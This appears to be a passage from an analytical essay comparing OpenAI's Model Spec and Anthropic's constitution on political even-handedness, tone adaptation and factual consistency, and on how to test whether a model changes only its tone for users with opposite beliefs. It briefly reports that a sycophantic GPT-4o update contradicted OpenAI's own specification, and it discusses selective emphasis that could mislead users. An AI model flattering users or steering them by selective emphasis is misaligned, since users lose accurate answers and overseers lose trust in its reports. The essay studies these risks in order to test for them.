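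Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, reaches much the same result with a different approach. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as placing more emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty. It also asks Claude to be fair to people across the political spectrum, use neutral terms, and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

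Under either document, a chatbot should tell the user that violent crime fell in 2025. Anthropic says more explicitly that even-handedness doesn't justify false balance, while the passages Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's Spec focus more on leaving decisions to the user. Under both approaches, it is still difficult to decide when evidence is clear enough. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they help little with difficult cases.

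Published guidance also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the sycophantic GPT-4o update went against OpenAI's own specification. A developer still has to test whether a model follows its instructions when a user is angry or insistent.

### The same facts in a different tone

These documents allow a model to adjust its manner to the user while keeping the facts the same. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described its models' default style as warm and empathetic but adaptable. If a user firmly believes that crime rose, a chatbot could say it is easy to see why they might think so, then give the FBI's figure. It could give the figure immediately to someone who merely asked. Both users would get the same figure and caveats, stated with the same confidence.

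The main argument for matching a chatbot's tone to users' beliefs while keeping the facts the same is that people react to wording as well as content, as Molnar and Loewenstein found when they called the same belief "incorrect" or "different". A considerate reply might keep a user in the conversation long enough to look at the evidence. Because the facts stay the same, developers can check every version of an answer against one standard, and users with opposite beliefs can compare answers without finding a contradiction. This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. There seems to be no published experiment that tests this approach and measures whether people accept more right answers without also accepting more wrong ones.

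One objection is that tone and content are hard to separate. "Crime may have fallen" sounds more polite than "crime fell", but it also expresses less certainty. Calling a false belief "different" might be kinder than calling it wrong, but it could leave the user thinking that both views are equally sound. Developers can partly address this by treating the model's stated confidence as a fact that must stay the same for every user.

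Emphasis is harder to control, as Chandra and colleagues' simulations of selective truth-telling suggest. If a chatbot began by telling one user about the rise in the victim survey from 2021 to 2022 and told another only about the fall in 2025, both would hear true statements but might draw opposite conclusions. Both answers would therefore also need to include the same important figures and caveats, in roughly the same position.

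Yazan and colleagues' result on warmth raises a different concern. If a friendly tone makes people accept wrong answers as well as right ones, a chatbot that becomes friendlier whenever it expects resistance will be most persuasive on the claims users are most inclined to question. This will do more good than harm if the model is usually right on those claims, but more harm than good if the users who object tend to be those who know better. In either case, a plain, polite reply is safer than an enthusiastic one.

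The model also has to know something about the user before it can adapt. A guess about someone's politics based on their age or way of writing would often be wrong, and users might resent even a correct one. OpenAI's new Spec has a section on using conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer, and Mowshowitz reports that it warns models not to overgeneralize from them. A model could avoid most of this risk by responding only to what the user has said in the conversation. Someone who writes that crime obviously rose has already shown that a contrary answer will be unwelcome, so the model doesn't need to infer how they vote.

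A developer can test whether a model changes only its tone for users with opposite beliefs by showing its replies to readers who don't know what the users believed. The readers write down what each reply claims and how likely it makes the claim sound. If their descriptions differ depending on what the user believed, the model has changed more than its tone.
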